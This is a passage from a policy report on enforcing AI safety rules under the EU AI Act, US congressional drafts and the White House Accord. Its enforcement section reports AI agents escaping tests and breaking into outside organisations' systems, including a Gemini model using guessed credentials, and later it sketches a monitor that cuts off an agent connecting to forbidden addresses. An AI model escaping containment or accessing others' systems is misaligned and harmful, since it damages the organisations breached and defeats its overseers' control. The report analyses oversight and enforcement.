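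To impose such a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Without a numerical limit, it would have to compare what the provider did with what a careful developer would have done. It could look at other companies' practices, the provider's own warnings and promises, and the state of the art in testing. The provider would answer, in many cases correctly, that experts disagree about all of these.

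The same rules also let the Commission fine a provider that ignores a formal request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. These violations are much easier to prove than breaches of the safety duties themselves, because nobody has to decide how safe the model is.

The Code of Practice partly fills in what Article 55 leaves open. The European Commission says it sets out how providers can demonstrate compliance, including through external evaluations. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but those that do not follow it must do so by other adequate means.

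Following the code is good evidence of compliance but gives no presumption of conformity. In a dispute over a model that turned out to be dangerous, a provider that had followed the code would still have to persuade the Commission that its measures were adequate under Article 55. The code also leaves some of its own terms open. For example, it relies on external evaluators, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has still been working out how qualified and independent they must be.

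The Commission could remove some of this uncertainty by writing technical rules itself. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt common specifications, which do create a presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it has asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It must also not expect to be able to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time.

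The standards bodies have missed their deadlines for standards on the robustness of high-risk systems, so the Commission could probably adopt common specifications under Article 41 if it concluded that the new drafting projects would take too long. It cannot do so yet for general-purpose models because it has never requested a standard for them. It could start the process by requesting one, but would then have to give the standards bodies a chance to respond.

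A common specification would not supply a missing test either, but it could settle open questions that are matters of choice. The Commission could decide how many hours outside experts must spend attacking a model, who selects them and which records a provider must keep. Critics could fairly object that officials have less engineering knowledge than a standards committee, but the committees have no better claim to make these choices, and a provider would at least know what to do.

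### The first enforcement cases

In the first reported use of its new powers, the Commission asked some leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It did not name the developers.

By then, AI agents had broken out of tests at more than one company. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model used guessed credentials to enter three companies' systems.

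In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

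On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026) reported both statements two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The cases were therefore still at the information-gathering stage.

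The Commission's first difficulty may be showing that the Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission cannot act on the incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

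The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is hard to classify as such testing, since the companies did not mean to test their models on anyone else's servers. The Commission would have a better argument if the escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale. The provider would then already have had a duty to assess the risk of losing control of the model, and the incident would be evidence of how well the provider had assessed that risk.

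Shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, its Executive Vice-President for technology said that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). If the lawyers are right, a developer would then have to run dangerous tests before a release, but the Act would not cover how it ran them.

Once past this obstacle, the Commission would not need a benchmark to show that something had gone wrong, because it would have logs of an agent breaking into another company's systems. It would still have to show that a careful developer would have prevented the break-in, perhaps with evidence that the developer left an internet connection open or ignored an alarm. Companies can reasonably complain that an open-ended duty does not tell them in advance how much protection is enough. That complaint is weak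 after a break-in, because no developer needs a numerical limit to know that its agents should not enter other people's systems without permission, but it is much stronger when a model has harmed nobody and its risks are in dispute.

The Commission also has few people to do this work. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of a report by Pisonero Hernández for Agence Europe. The EU plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027. Until then the AI Office will depend heavily on documents from the companies it is investigating.

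### Powers to stop a release

An investigation after an incident comes too late to protect the people who were harmed. Members of the US Congress have therefore discussed giving the federal government a say before AI systems are released, but none of the proposals covered here has become law.

**The Great American AI Act** is the most detailed proposal and the closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law.

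According to DLA Piper, the draft would also have the government license and supervise "independent verification organisations", which developers would hire for their audits. Licensing would partly solve the problem of unqualified or lenient auditors. But if auditors still checked each developer against the developer's own framework, a weak framework would remain easy to meet, and larger fines would only give developers another reason to promise little.

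In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the present minimum requirements into a maximum. Trahan's office answered that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. That would preserve most existing duties but stop states from adding stricter ones while Congress waited for better tests. The proposal was still a discussion draft in late July.

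**The Senate draft.** Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a Senate bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters obtained in September. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

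The two parts of the Senate draft would require different evidence. Under the duty of care, the government would have to show that a company had designed its product carelessly, which internal documents can prove without any benchmark. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A court could weigh documents showing such dismissals as it would in any other negligence case.

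To defend a decision to block a model, the government would instead need evidence about the model itself, and the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose experts who have seen all the tests put the chance that a model could materially help someone build a biological weapon at 10 to 40 per cent. On that evidence, the government would lose if it had to show that this chance is above 50 per cent, and the company would lose if it had to show that it is below 5 per cent. Congress can decide who bears the burden without waiting for a better test.

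A company could object that officials might block a harmless model on weak evidence and cost it billions of dollars. Judicial review offers some protection, and Congress could add more by letting officials block a model only after testers have shown that it has a dangerous ability. Today's tests can often show this, but the rule would let through any model whose dangerous abilities the testers failed to bring out.

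Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that comes closest to a performance requirement. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would evaluate the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Auditors would therefore judge a developer against a public standard rather than the developer's own promises.

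The plan leaves the hardest work to NIST, which would have to write standards for risks, such as loss of control, that nobody can yet measure well. A committee aide suggested dividing the testing by expertise, with national security experts testing whether AI helps with weapons and private testers checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape from tests. NIST could start with controls that assessors can already inspect and add behavioural limits later, since the plan expects it to update the standards. But the plan has no legislative text, and its supporters have not decided on the penalties. Cantwell was not part of the talks on Thune's bill.

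### The White House Accord

The US government already has a voluntary agreement with the leading developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord set no deadlines, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that the one-page text provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

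The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House statement.

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a team of their own staff to watch over the safety of their models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
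| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline, and a company can keep its promise to hire one just by signing a contract. The minimum standards are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own.

The subject of the controls is more concrete. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. A company could turn this into a standard that an outsider can check by stating, for example, that an agent under test may connect only to a fixed list of addresses, and that a separate monitor must cut it off within a minute if it reaches any other. An auditor could then try 200 forbidden connections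 and count the failures. The published deadlines do not require the companies to be this specific.

One objection to the accord is that it leaves the industry to police itself. The chief executive of a firm that sells AI audits sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but her question is reasonable, because a company that chooses an undemanding auditor keeps its promise as fully as one that opens all its records.

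Supporters of the accord can point to its speed, since the companies are due to hire auditors three months after signing, while the Illinois audit duty does not begin until 2028. The accord also refers to future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company added its new internal standards to its framework, California could sue it for breaking them. A company that kept the standards private would avoid that risk, although a court might still ask to see them in a negligence case.
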